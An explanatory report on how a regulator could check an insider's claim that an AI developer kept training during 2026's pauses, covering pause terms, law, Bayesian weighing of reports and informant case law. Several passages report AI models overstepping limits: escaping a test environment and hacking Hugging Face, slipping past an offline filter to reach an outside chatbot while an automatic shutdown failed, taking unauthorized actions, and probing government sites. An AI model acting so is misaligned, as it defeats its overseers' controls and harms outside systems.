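# Corroborating or refuting an insider's claim that a paused AI developer kept training

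## What would it mean for a paused developer to have kept training?

AI developers such as the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic build their models through training, a long computation on thousands of specialised chips that gives a model its abilities. In 2026 both companies announced that they had stopped or postponed part of this work for safety reasons. Such a pause is a developer's commitment to stop a stated kind of training for a stated time or until it has met a stated condition.

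Outsiders have few ways to check such a commitment. Training happens inside guarded data centres, and a run may leave no public trace unless the finished model goes on sale. The people most likely to notice a breach work for the developer or for one of its suppliers, such as a firm that rents it computing power. If one of them tells a regulator that training continued, that allegation is an insider report. It may be true, mistaken or malicious, and few other people can see the activity it describes.

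No insider's claim that a developer kept training during the pauses of 2026 has become public, but some people already count on an insider to speak up if one does. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted Anthropic's latest announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether anyone could tell the pause apart from the natural gap between two training runs. Another replied that if the company was using the delay as cover to race ahead, "someone would whistleblow". The evidence an insider would need depends on what the developer promised, and the promises of 2026 were much narrower than the headlines about them.

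### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

A model is, physically, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training changes those numbers. Using the model does not.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, and the training program adjusts the weights after every batch to make the predictions slightly better. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. A grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running a model to produce outputs without changing its weights. Answering a customer is inference, and so is most evaluation, in which staff test what a model can do.

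These definitions are harder to apply in a data centre, because RL involves a great deal of inference. To learn from a thousand attempts at a task, the model first has to make them, and the chips that produce those attempts do much the same work as chips that serve customers. The process counts as training only because the model's weights are later changed. A technician who looks after the cooling of a cluster (a group of chips wired together to work as one machine) can see that it is busy, but not whether any weights are changing.

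Safety work may also keep a developer's chips very busy after it stops training, which makes it harder to tell whether training has continued. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes how the company used its strongest models and a lot of computing power to attack the barriers around its training systems and find weak points.

### What the pauses of 2026 covered

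In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. By 30 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had said that the incident forced the company to pause its own model training. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a much narrower pause than his statement suggested. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models "intended for deployment" for two weeks, and its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that other research and work on customer products also continued. OpenAI did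 not list any halt to pretraining.

A second set of restrictions applied job by job. Straight after the July incident, OpenAI stopped research clusters from running its frontier models in jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided for each job whether it could restart. By mid-August, some training of Astra, an upcoming model that the company thought might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, met the new security rules and was going ahead, but many other Astra jobs were still waiting. Work on Astra that week could therefore have been permitted or not, depending on the job.

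The September pause was broader. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and the running of its most capable models with tools until it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing. OpenAI announced the pause within hours of its disclosures on Friday 25 September. It set no end date. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that OpenAI itself would judge. OpenAI restarted RL training and internal inference on 1 October. The public learned of this on 23 October, from OpenAI's post and from news stories such as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

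Anthropic's pauses differed in scope again. Around the start of September, it disclosed that it had stopped work in some training environments while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened the sealed-off spaces in which models run (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller research continued. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no incident prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if necessary. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, added that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from RL, pretraining and inference to projects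 that included alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Neither pause was a general stop, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

The same essay contained a different type of promise, that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz described the wait as experimental. An insider could also allege a breach of this rule, but the breach would consist of inference, so evidence about training would be irrelevant.

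Each of these commitments is vague enough that an honest witness could be wrong about whether it was broken. OpenAI gave the length of its August pause but not the start and end dates, and did not quantify "smaller-scale". Anthropic named a stage of training and two months, but the start of pretraining is somewhat vague, since developers commonly make small trial runs to choose settings before the main run. The announcement does not make clear whether a trial run in December would be a breach. Unless a pause specifies which models, what kind of training and which dates it covers, a developer cannot clearly keep or break it.

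### True reports of training that prove no breach

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI told a regulator in mid-August that RL was running on an unreleased model, and that the job used 1,500 chips when the largest planned run would have needed 60,000 (the numbers are invented). The engineer would be describing real training, but the published terms probably allowed it. The regulator would first have to learn whether the job ran during the two weeks, and then whether the model was meant for deployment. Evidence of the model's purpose would be in plans and messages, because the chips do the same thing whatever the purpose is. Whether the same job broke the pause could therefore depend on whether the company meant to release the model or use it only for research. Many small runs might also add up to something like the largest one, but the August wording sets no threshold for when they would.

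The engineer could easily have made the claim in good faith. For 19 days, from 30 July to 18 August, the public had Altman's remark that OpenAI had paused training but no published list of exceptions. Someone who had heard the remark and then saw a training job start would have had good reason to think the company was lying.

In the second case, OpenAI's pause ends on 1 October without a public announcement. On 10 October, an engineer correctly reports that the company is training its most capable models. A regulator who compares the report with the public record finds a contradiction, because the latest public statement, from late September, is that training has stopped. But OpenAI had promised to resume when it was confident in its safeguards, and its statement, as reported, included no promise to announce when it did, so the engineer has revealed something the public did not know but not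 a breach.

An investigator could settle the matter by establishing who decided to resume training, when, and on what evidence that the condition had been met. A dated approval from before 1 October would answer the allegation almost completely, while a memo written after the regulator's first call would be much weaker evidence. Restarting training on 29 September, for example, would be a breach even though only two days of the pause remained.

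Second-hand accounts can also get dates wrong. The Reuters story that KSL carried puts the escape that led to the September pause on 2 September, but TechSpot, drawing on OpenAI's incident report, puts it on 20 September. The later date fits better with a pause announced that same week. Since news outlets can differ by 18 days on a published event, a regulator should not treat one wrong date in an insider's report as proof that the insider made up the claim.

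That escape is the third case, in which a run continued because a control failed. On 20 September, an internal research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it offline and used it to ask an outside chatbot a question. According to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

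This happened before the September pause, so it did not break it. It may have broken a rule OpenAI had published in August, under which staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false. If the same failure happened during a pause, an engineer would correctly observe that covered training had continued for hours after the order to stop. Whether that counts as having kept training is partly a matter of wording, but the regulator's response should depend on what the developer knew and how fast it acted. Training that someone stopped by hand after two and a half hours looks like a fault in a safety system, which is itself serious, but training that ran for two and a half days while managers read the progress charts would look like a decision to continue.

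### Who can receive the report, and when a broken pause is unlawful

Ending a voluntary pause early is not in itself illegal. It becomes a legal matter if a law already bound the developer to the commitment, or if the developer said something false about it.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, can apply in both ways. It covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places stricter duties on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk and follow it, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The regulator should therefore first check whether the framework covers the pause. OpenAI's two weeks without RL may well have fallen outside its Preparedness Framework, since the company said its new approach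 "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The restrictions on Astra are more closely tied to the framework, because OpenAI connected them to a danger threshold that the framework defines.

Even if a developer's framework doesn't mention a pause, falsely claiming to have paused could violate California's SB 53, which also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. The law excepts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exception would probably cover a company whose shutdown system failed without its knowledge, but it would be little help to one that announced a safety pause while its managers knowingly kept the run going.

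California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 and can take reports from employees. The law's special whistleblower protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage risk, which usually excludes an engineer who keeps a cluster running. That engineer has to rely on the state's general protection for employees who tell a government agency about something they have reasonable cause to believe violates a statute. The less legally binding the pause is, the weaker this protection is for someone who reports a breach of it. An insider would benefit from seeing a lawyer before making a report.

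SB 53 did not create inspectors with a right to enter data centres. The Attorney General would seek documents and testimony through the investigative subpoenas available under general state law. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, but a broken pause does not in itself count as one. Every three months, the office also receives summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An investigator could compare those summaries with the insider's account without asking the developer for anything.

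The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has stronger tools. It accepts reports, including anonymous ones, through an online whistleblower channel, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to write and implement a safety framework. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require documents and information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, with access to source code if necessary, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for a wrong or misleading answer to a formal request. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold, so the Office has a dated record to compare with a claim about a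 secret run.

The Act deals with models that a developer places on the European market, so a company accused of continuing to train a research model could argue that it never meant to release it. Most engineers in San Francisco also couldn't enforce the EU's protection against retaliation, because their contracts don't come under EU law.

American federal law has no rule specific to training pauses, but it does prohibit deception. The Federal Trade Commission can act against statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that affects their choices, and it can compel documents, written answers and testimony. Probably few people choose a chatbot by its maker's training schedule, but a delay of six weeks or more to the next model plausibly affects the value of Anthropic's shares, which, as Lotz pointed out, had been trading for less than two weeks when Amodei published the essay.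 A knowingly false statement about the delay could be securities fraud, for which the Securities and Exchange Commission can subpoena records and witnesses. The same anti-fraud rule covers shares in unlisted companies.

Under these federal rules, a lie about the present differs from a plan that changed. "We have paused training" is false if the run is still going when the speaker says it. "We will start in January", followed by a start in December, may only be a change of mind, unless the speaker never meant it. OpenAI's silence between 1 and 23 October is somewhere between the two. Its September announcement was true when the company made it but became outdated a few days later, and whether anyone had a right to a correction depends on who was relying on it and for what.

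More authorities will join the list on 1 January 2027, when New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which both closely resemble the Californian law, take effect. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit of whether large developers followed their frameworks, so auditors would check a pause written into a framework even if no insider came forward.

### The allegation in checkable form

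The claim "They never stopped training" is too vague to investigate. Before asking anyone for records, the regulator should rewrite it so that each part could turn out true or false. In the example below, the developer, the pause and all the numbers are invented. The developer has announced that from 1 March to 30 April it will do no RL on any model more capable than those it already sells.

| Part of the claim | As the insider first put it | In checkable form |
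|---|---|---|
| Run | "the new model" | the RL run that staff call R7, on a model due for release in the summer |
| Cluster | "our big data centre" | about 8,000 chips in the second hall of a rented site |
| Dates | "during the pause" | without a break from 9 to 23 March |
| Activity | "it's training" | the weights changed, and the system saved a new copy every six hours |
| Rule | "they promised to stop" | the announcement of 1 March, with no exception or early end approved before 9 March |
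| Knowledge | "everyone knows" | the head of research approved the run in writing on 8 March |

The run, dates, activity and rule together make up the breach. If R7 was an evaluation that left the weights unchanged, or if the model was no more capable than those already on sale, the allegation fails, however sincere the insider was. The cluster mostly helps the investigator know where to look, so if the insider names the right run but the wrong building, the regulator should correct the entry and continue. Knowledge distinguishes a deliberate decision from an accident and affects the legal consequences, but covered training took place whether or not the head of research signed off on it.

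A precise claim also makes it possible to clear the developer. A company can show what 8,000 particular chips were doing between 9 and 23 March, but no one can realistically prove that a company with several hundred thousand chips did no forbidden training anywhere in two months. Such an answer clears the company of this run only, so a regulator that suspects other runs will have to write them down as separate claims.

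## How far should one report move a regulator?

A regulator that has put the allegation into checkable form still has only one person's word for it. The weight of that report depends on how likely someone would be to make it if the developer had broken its pause, and how likely if the developer had not. Bayes' rule combines these two probabilities with what the regulator believed beforehand.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19, because there is one case with a breach for every 19 without. In odds form the rule is:

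odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the regulator gave a breach a 5% chance before anyone came forward (the prior). Suppose also that an insider reports a breach 30% of the time when there is one and 2% of the time when there isn't. The likelihood ratio is 30 ÷ 2, or 15. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by 15 gives odds of 15 to 19, which is a probability of 15/34, or about 44%.

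Counting cases leads to the same answer. Out of 1,000 pauses like this one, developers break 50 and keep 950. The broken pauses produce 15 reports and the kept ones produce 19. A regulator holding one of these 34 reports can't yet tell which group it came from, so the chance that it is true is 15 in 34, or about 44%.

One report has therefore turned a remote possibility into nearly an even chance. But the result depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. If false reports are twice as common, the 44% drops to 28%. If they stay at 2% but the prior is 1%, it drops to 13%. The table below holds the chance of a true report at 30% and varies the other two numbers.

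| Prior | False reports in 1% of kept pauses | In 2% | In 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 13% | 7% |
| 5% | 61% | 44% | 28% |
| 20% | 88% | 79% | 65% |

A 2% false-report rate means that someone makes a false report in 2 of every 100 kept pauses, not that 98% of reports are true. In the example, more than half of the reports are false because kept pauses far outnumber broken ones. For the same reason, a regulator that finds most of its reports unfounded can't conclude that the people who send them are careless or dishonest.

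A report is "false" here if no forbidden training took place, whatever the insider believed. The 2% would include an OpenAI engineer who correctly described a small RL job in August, when the published terms allowed it.

### Where the prior comes from

Nobody has measured how often AI developers break their pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about five pauses or restrictions in 2026. Even if they kept every one, that would barely narrow the range of plausible rates, because a developer that breaks one pause in ten would still keep five in a row 59% of the time. The regulator's prior probability that a developer broke its pause is therefore a judgement, and the regulator should base it on grounds it could later defend to a court or to the developer.

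A developer is unlikely to be tempted to break a pause that barely sets it back, such as two weeks without RL on one family of models. The temptation is greater if the pause has no end date and a rival is about to release a stronger model, and greater still if the paused run was nearly finished. The regulator has to weigh this competitive pressure against what the company would lose if someone exposed a violation, which may be a great deal if it has just sold shares to the public.

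The developer's record counts mainly where an outsider has checked it. A deliberate breach of an earlier safety commitment would be a good reason to set the prior well above 5%. Loose talk, such as Altman's remark in July, is no sign that a company would break its published terms. It does make honest misunderstandings among the staff more likely, so it should raise the estimated false-report rate and leave the prior unchanged.

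Existing monitoring lowers the prior probability of secret training, but only in the places the monitors can see. If an embedded assessor (an outside evaluator with continuing access inside the company) can read the list of jobs on the main cluster, a secret run there would require more people to lie. That access doesn't make a secret run less likely on a cluster that the developer rents elsewhere and has not mentioned.

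The best time to write down the prior is the day the developer announces the pause. An official who sets it after reading the insider's report will probably let the report influence it and so count the same evidence twice.

### What it means that nobody else has spoken

The absence of any report is weak evidence that the developer kept its word. In the example, nobody speaks up in 70% of broken pauses and 98% of kept ones, so silence lowers the probability that the developer broke the pause from 5% to 3.6%.

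Once one person has reported, the silence of the others who would have seen the run counts against the claim, and more strongly the more of them there are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each person who knows of a breach has a 1.7% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 21 people know, the chance that at least one reports is 30%, as in the example, and the chance that exactly one does is 25%. Assuming that a single false report still arrives in 2% of cases where the developer kept the pause, the probability of a breach after exactly one report is 40%, slightly below the original 44%. If 200 people know of a breach, the regulator should expect three or four reports, and the chance of getting exactly one is only 11%. The probability of a breach after exactly one report is then 23%.

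The regulator should ask the insider early on how many colleagues must have known about the run. A two-week run on 8,000 chips needs some people to watch for failures and others to approve the use of the chips. A claim that hundreds of staff saw the run is in some ways harder to believe than a claim that only a small closed team did.

The 23% depends on people deciding independently whether to report, and they probably don't. Colleagues share managers, confidentiality agreements and worries about their jobs. Some may think that somebody else has already told the regulator. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* uses the term "chilling effect" for workers' perception that their employer suppresses or discourages safety concerns. The commission upheld allegations of such an atmosphere in the operations department of the Saint Lucie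 nuclear plant. In a department like that, the silence of 199 colleagues would mean much less, and in any workplace it means little in the first few days.

Research on corporate fraud also suggests that silence is the normal response. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, quote the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales, who found it surprising "that some talk at all". Employees exposed 17% of the 216 fraud cases at large American companies that the three economists examined, but that figure covers only known frauds. Nobody can directly observe the chance that a given fraud leads to a report, because frauds that stay hidden are missing from the data, so the 30% in the example is a guess.

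### Mistakes, half-knowledge, grudges and lies

The 2% lumps together people who are wrong for quite different reasons.

An honest insider may misread the event itself. An engineer might mistake a large evaluation for RL, or remember a job from late February as one from March, after the pause began.

An insider with partial knowledge sees correctly but lacks a fact that changes the meaning, such as an exception in the pause's terms or an approval to resume. For example, an employee whom Anthropic moved to another project during its delay could notice that their old cluster was still busy but have no way to find out what it was doing. Because the pauses of 2026 were so narrow, this is probably the most common way to be wrong about one.

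A grievance gives a person a motive to report, but the report may still be true. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite Anechiarico and Jacobs's study of New York City's administration, in which some poorly performing employees filed claims to keep their jobs or harass their supervisors. They also quote a practitioner who complained about whistleblowers raising issues to protect themselves after mediocre work, but who conceded finding "some merit" in the issues. An engineer passed over for promotion is more likely than a contented one to report a real breach, and also more likely to mistake something innocent for a breach. Resentment lowers the report's likelihood ratio only if it increases the chance of a false report by a larger factor than the chance of a true one, so a regulator that discounts every angry witness will lose some good evidence.

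An insider who fabricates a report knows that no forbidden training took place. The insider might want revenge or job protection, or a competitor may have arranged the story. Rewards and penalties can change how often people fabricate reports.

The distinction affects both the probability estimate and how the regulator should treat the witness. Suppose half of the 2% comes from people who never saw the full terms of the pause. Among staff who have read the terms, the false-report rate would be about 1%. If the chance of a true report stayed at 30%, a report from one of them would bring the probability that the developer kept training to 61%. A witness who made an honest mistake or knew only some of the facts will usually help clear it up if an investigator explains which fact is missing.

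### How often do reports hold up?

Regulators and companies in other fields publish the share of reports they substantiate, meaning that an investigation found enough evidence to support them. Nuclear power is perhaps the closest comparison, because employees of private companies also report technical violations to a specialist regulator there. From 2020 to 2024, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission substantiated on average about 22% of the concerns it received about reactors and 47% of those about users of nuclear materials, such as fuel plants and hospitals. In 2024 alone, the rates were 18% and 39%, though some of that year's cases were still open.

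A substantiation rate depends on whether it counts allegations or the separate concerns within them. One allegation usually contains one to three concerns, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* counts an allegation as substantiated if at least one of its concerns is. By that standard, an insider's allegation that was wrong about the training run but right about a falsified safety record would count as substantiated.

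The largest collection of figures for ordinary workplaces is NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). NAVEX sells software for handling such reports, and its data cover 2.37 million of them from 4,052 organisations in 2025. The median organisation substantiated 44%, wholly or in part, which matches the worked example's result only by coincidence. The median was 50% for reports from people who gave their names and 34% for anonymous ones.

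The odds of being substantiated were about twice as high for a named report as for an anonymous one. But a regulator shouldn't automatically halve the odds when an insider withholds a name, because anonymous reporters may complain about different things, and investigators often can't ask them anything further. At the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters ever returned to the system after filing. Substantiation rates also varied widely between organisations, from 8% to 83% across the middle 80% of them. By subject, the overall rate was 83% for imminent threats to people, animals or property and 16% for retaliation.

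A report that investigators fail to substantiate may still be true. The nuclear commission receives discrimination complaints from workers who say their employer punished them for raising a concern. By 30 April 2025, it had not substantiated any of the complaints from 2024, but most of those that warranted investigation were still open. The rest had usually closed because the worker withdrew the complaint before the commission reached a conclusion. The lack of substantiated complaints therefore does not show how many of the workers were wrong.

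NAVEX leaves reports with "insufficient information" out of its substantiation rate, which would be lower if it counted them as unsubstantiated. In a case about a training pause, the developer might have deleted the relevant logs on its normal schedule before the investigator asked for them. The claim would then be unsubstantiated, and the regulator would know little more than before.

Statistics on tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays people whose information leads to large penalties, are an even poorer guide to how often reports are true. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) says that it received about 27,000 tips that year and made awards to 48 people. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the number of awards rose to 65 in fiscal year 2026. Dividing 48 by 27,000 gives 0.18%, but this doesn't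 show that the other tips were false. An award requires penalties of more than $1 million and original information that led to the case, and it comes only after the case has ended, often for a tip from an earlier year. Two people also sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips. A regulator that opens a channel for reports on AI developers could likewise find that one or two people send a large share of them.

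None of these rates can replace the invented 2%, because the share of reports that held up depends on how common violations are as well as on how reliable the reporters are. In the table above, equally reliable staff produce reports that are true 13% of the time where breaches are rare and 79% of the time where they are common. A nuclear plant has to follow many detailed rules, so small violations are bound to happen, whereas a training pause is a single rule for a few weeks.

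The people who report are different too. In the commission's figures for 2024, licensed companies brought 48% of the concerns about deliberate or careless violations, and many workplace hotline reports are about rudeness, discrimination or pay. The investigators also have advantages that an AI regulator lacks, such as resident inspectors at reactors and long experience of which records to ask for. Even so, the rates make it hard to defend a policy of believing every insider or of ignoring all who come alone.

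### Counting the malicious ones

Figures on deliberately false reports are scarcer. Spagnolo and Nyrerod complain in *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* that much of the writing about paying whistleblowers, even from important institutions, has no empirical backing.

The lowest figure in circulation for false whistleblower reports comes from *False Narratives Around False Whistleblower Reporting* (2024) by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. It covers cases under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the American government. Whistleblowers filed 15,964 of these cases between the 1987 and 2023 fiscal years. The firm searched a legal database for cases where the defendant had asked the court to make the whistleblower pay its legal fees. It found 121, and the court agreed in 43 of them, which the firm counts as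 findings that the whistleblower sued to harass the defendant.

That is 0.27% of all cases. The article gives 0.0027%, a hundred times too low, apparently because someone put a percent sign after the fraction 0.0027.

Even 0.27% is a minimum, because a court can award these fees only if the government stayed out of the case, the defendant won, and the claim was clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or brought mainly to harass. The figure leaves out malicious cases that settled and those in which the defendant never asked for its fees. Someone who sues also has to swear to the complaint, which probably deters many people who would fill in an anonymous web form. The figure is decent evidence that courts rarely find malice in sworn lawsuits, but almost no evidence of how often people would invent a story for an AI regulator.

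Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto also point out that the SEC had barred only five people from its programme by August 2024. The SEC then barred five more in the 2025 fiscal year. It barred these people for repeatedly claiming awards without a plausible link to the case, so neither number measures false tips.

### Does protecting insiders bring more unfounded reports?

Legal protection makes it safer to report both real and imaginary breaches. Mechtenberg and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment to test which effect matters more. Nearly all of the 600 participants were students at the University of Hamburg.

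In each of 30 rounds, the participants played in groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could gain 50 points at the bystander's expense by misbehaving. The employee chose whether to send the prosecutor a report requesting an investigation if the employer had misbehaved, and whether to send one if the employer had not. The prosecutor saw only whether a report had arrived. The prosecutor lost points by investigating, but an investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer was then fined 60 points. At the end of the round the employer could dismiss the employee, and a dismissed employee earned nothing.

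Half of the employees, at random, had low productivity, and the employer made more money by replacing them. These employees had an obvious reason to send a false report if reporting protected them from dismissal. The main versions of the game differed in what an employee had to do to get that protection:

- In the first version, nothing protected the employee.
- In the second, any report did. This imitates American and British law, which asks only for a reasonable belief that something is wrong.
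- In the third, the report also had to lead to an investigation.
- In the fourth, the investigation also had to find misbehaviour.

When any report brought protection, employees reported more of the real misbehaviour, but they also sent unfounded reports. Prosecutors noticed that reports had become less informative and acted on them less often. As a result, protection did not reduce employers' misbehaviour, although the theory had predicted it would. The third version had much the same results as the second. In the fourth, where a false report gained the employee nothing, employees sent far fewer false reports and employers misbehaved less.

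The prosecutors' caution made sense given their payoffs. Compared with doing nothing, they lost 20 points for investigating an innocent employer and gained 10 for investigating a guilty one. Investigating was therefore worthwhile only if the probability of guilt was above two-thirds, so they would not have acted on a report that left it at 44%. The experimenters chose those payoffs, and what a real regulator stands to gain or lose may be very different.

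Bayes' rule shows how this result affects the weight of a report. Suppose protection doubles the chance that someone reports a real breach, from 30% to 60%, but quadruples the false-report rate, from 2% to 8% (invented numbers again). The likelihood ratio then falls from 15 to 7.5, and with a 5% prior, a report raises the probability of a breach to 28% instead of 44%. The regulator hears about twice as many real breaches, but each report is weaker evidence. The absence of a report becomes more reassuring, lowering the probability of a breach to 2.2% instead of 3.6%.

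This doesn't mean that a regulator should protect only the insiders who turn out to be right. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, called the unfounded claims "fraudulent". That was accurate within the game, because every employee who sent one had chosen to report an innocent employer. But the game left out honest error and partial knowledge, which are probably the main problems in a dispute over a training pause. An engineer who has seen half of the evidence can't know in advance whether an investigation will confirm the rest, and might well stay silent if protection depended on it.

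The laboratory prosecutors also had less information than a real regulator would, because every report they received was the same bare request to investigate. When some employees began to lie, the prosecutors could only trust all of them less. A real insider can give names, dates and technical details, and someone who was there can usually give more of these than someone who wasn't.

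## What in a report shows that its author knows?

An investigator has to ask both how an informant knows something and why the informant should be believed, because an honest engineer may only be repeating gossip and one with firsthand knowledge may be lying. American courts have worked on both questions for more than sixty years, because police often want to search a home based on information from someone the judge will never meet.

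Their decisions concern the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits when police may stop or search people. They don't bind a regulator that asks an AI developer for documents, and such a request usually needs much weaker grounds. They are useful here only for their reasoning about what makes a tip believable.

### From two tests to one judgement

In *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), police officers had sworn only that they had "received reliable information from a credible person" about drugs in a house. The Supreme Court found this inadequate because the officers hadn't described what led the informant to conclude that drugs were there or given any reason to think the informant credible.

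The U.S. Supreme Court's *Spinelli v. United States* (1969) applied both tests strictly. An informant had told the FBI that William Spinelli was taking bets over two telephones, and gave the numbers. Agents followed Spinelli to an apartment and confirmed that it had those two telephones. The Court still rejected the warrant, because nobody had explained how the informant knew, and a story with so little detail could have come from "an offhand remark heard at a neighborhood bar". The Court contrasted this with a 1959 case. The informant in that case hadn't explained his knowledge either, but he had described a drug courier's clothes and the two mornings on which the courier might arrive by train, which was enough detail to suggest a good source.

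Justice Byron White, in a separate opinion, listed three ways of knowing that something is in a building: a person has seen it, inferred it from other facts, or heard about it from someone else. An engineer might have seen the system save new copies of a model's weights, inferred a training run because 8,000 chips stayed busy for two weeks, or heard about the run from a friend on the RL team. White wanted anyone who relied on an inference to state the facts behind it, so that the judge could decide what followed from them. A regulator needs those facts for the same reason, since a large evaluation could also keep the chips busy.

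The Court relaxed its approach after an anonymous letter reached the police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, in 1978. The writer accused a married couple, Lance and Sue Gates, of dealing drugs. The writer predicted that Sue would drive to Florida on 3 May and that Lance would fly down a few days later and drive the car back with drugs in the trunk. Agents watched him take a flight on 5 May, stay overnight in a room registered to his wife and set off north by car the next morning. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search warrant and stopped requiring a tip to pass each of the two tests separately. Strength on one could now make up for weakness on the other. A detailed first-hand account, for example, deserved extra weight even if the informant's motives were doubtful. The writer got one detail wrong, since Sue came back in the car instead of flying home.

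The U.S. Supreme Court was impressed that the writer had predicted what the couple would do, which outsiders could not easily have known. It used the same reasoning in *Alabama v. White* (1990). An anonymous caller had said that a woman would leave a certain building in a brown station wagon, drive to a named motel and have cocaine with her. Police saw her leave and take the direct route, and stopped her just before the motel. The Court upheld the stop, which requires less suspicion than a search warrant, but called it a close case. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that neighbours often know when someone leaves and where they are going, and that anyone with a grudge could have made the same call.

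### Confirming the innocent details

In 1995, an anonymous caller told Miami police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found three young men there, one in a plaid shirt, and took a gun from his pocket. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful. The caller had been right, but the officers had to justify the search by what they knew beforehand. The Court required a tip to be "reliable in its assertion of illegality". Anyone passing the bus stop could have described the shirt, so the description helped police find the person the caller meant but didn't show that the caller knew about the gun.

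A regulator could easily make the same mistake with a data centre. Suppose an insider alleges forbidden training on 8,000 chips in the second hall of a rented site, and an inspector confirms that the hall exists and holds 8,000 chips. Hundreds of employees and contractors could have supplied those facts, which would be true even if the developer had kept its word. To test the allegation, the regulator needs details that would differ if there had been no breach, such as whether the weights changed and which model the job was training.

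Judges have disagreed about how far an informant's accuracy on some points makes him believable on others. In *Spinelli*, Justice White imagined an informant who reports drugs in a locked safe and accurately describes the apartment. He doubted that confirming the description would make the claim about the drugs much more believable. In *Gates*, the majority thought that a letter writer who was right about the suspects' journey was probably right about their drugs too.

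For a regulator, the answer depends on why the report might be false. In the earlier hypothetical example, 15 of the 34 reports were true. Suppose first that outsiders with no access made up the 19 false ones. An investigator asks every informant to predict when the training job will restart after its next maintenance stop. If 60% of the informants with access predict correctly and 5% of the outsiders guess correctly, about nine true reports and one false report pass the test. A report that passes is then about 90% likely to be true.

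Now suppose that only four of the 19 were invented and the other 15 came from honest engineers who watched a real job and mistook an evaluation for RL. These engineers can predict the restart as well as anyone. Nine of their reports pass, as do the nine true ones, so the probability that a report is true rises only from 44% to 49%. A correct prediction is therefore strong evidence that a report wasn't invented, but almost no evidence that its author didn't make an honest mistake.

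Inside details may also be easier to get at an AI developer than the reasoning in *White* assumes. The Court thought that someone who knew the woman's plans probably also knew her secrets, because few people know another person's itinerary. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on accounts from five people familiar with the company, reports that anyone who could open OpenAI's main store of code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. According to a court filing, an engineer charged with hiding a recording device in a conference room had also used a staff AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. An insider who knows a run's internal name may therefore have had nothing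 to do with the run, but a detail that only a closed team could see would be stronger evidence.

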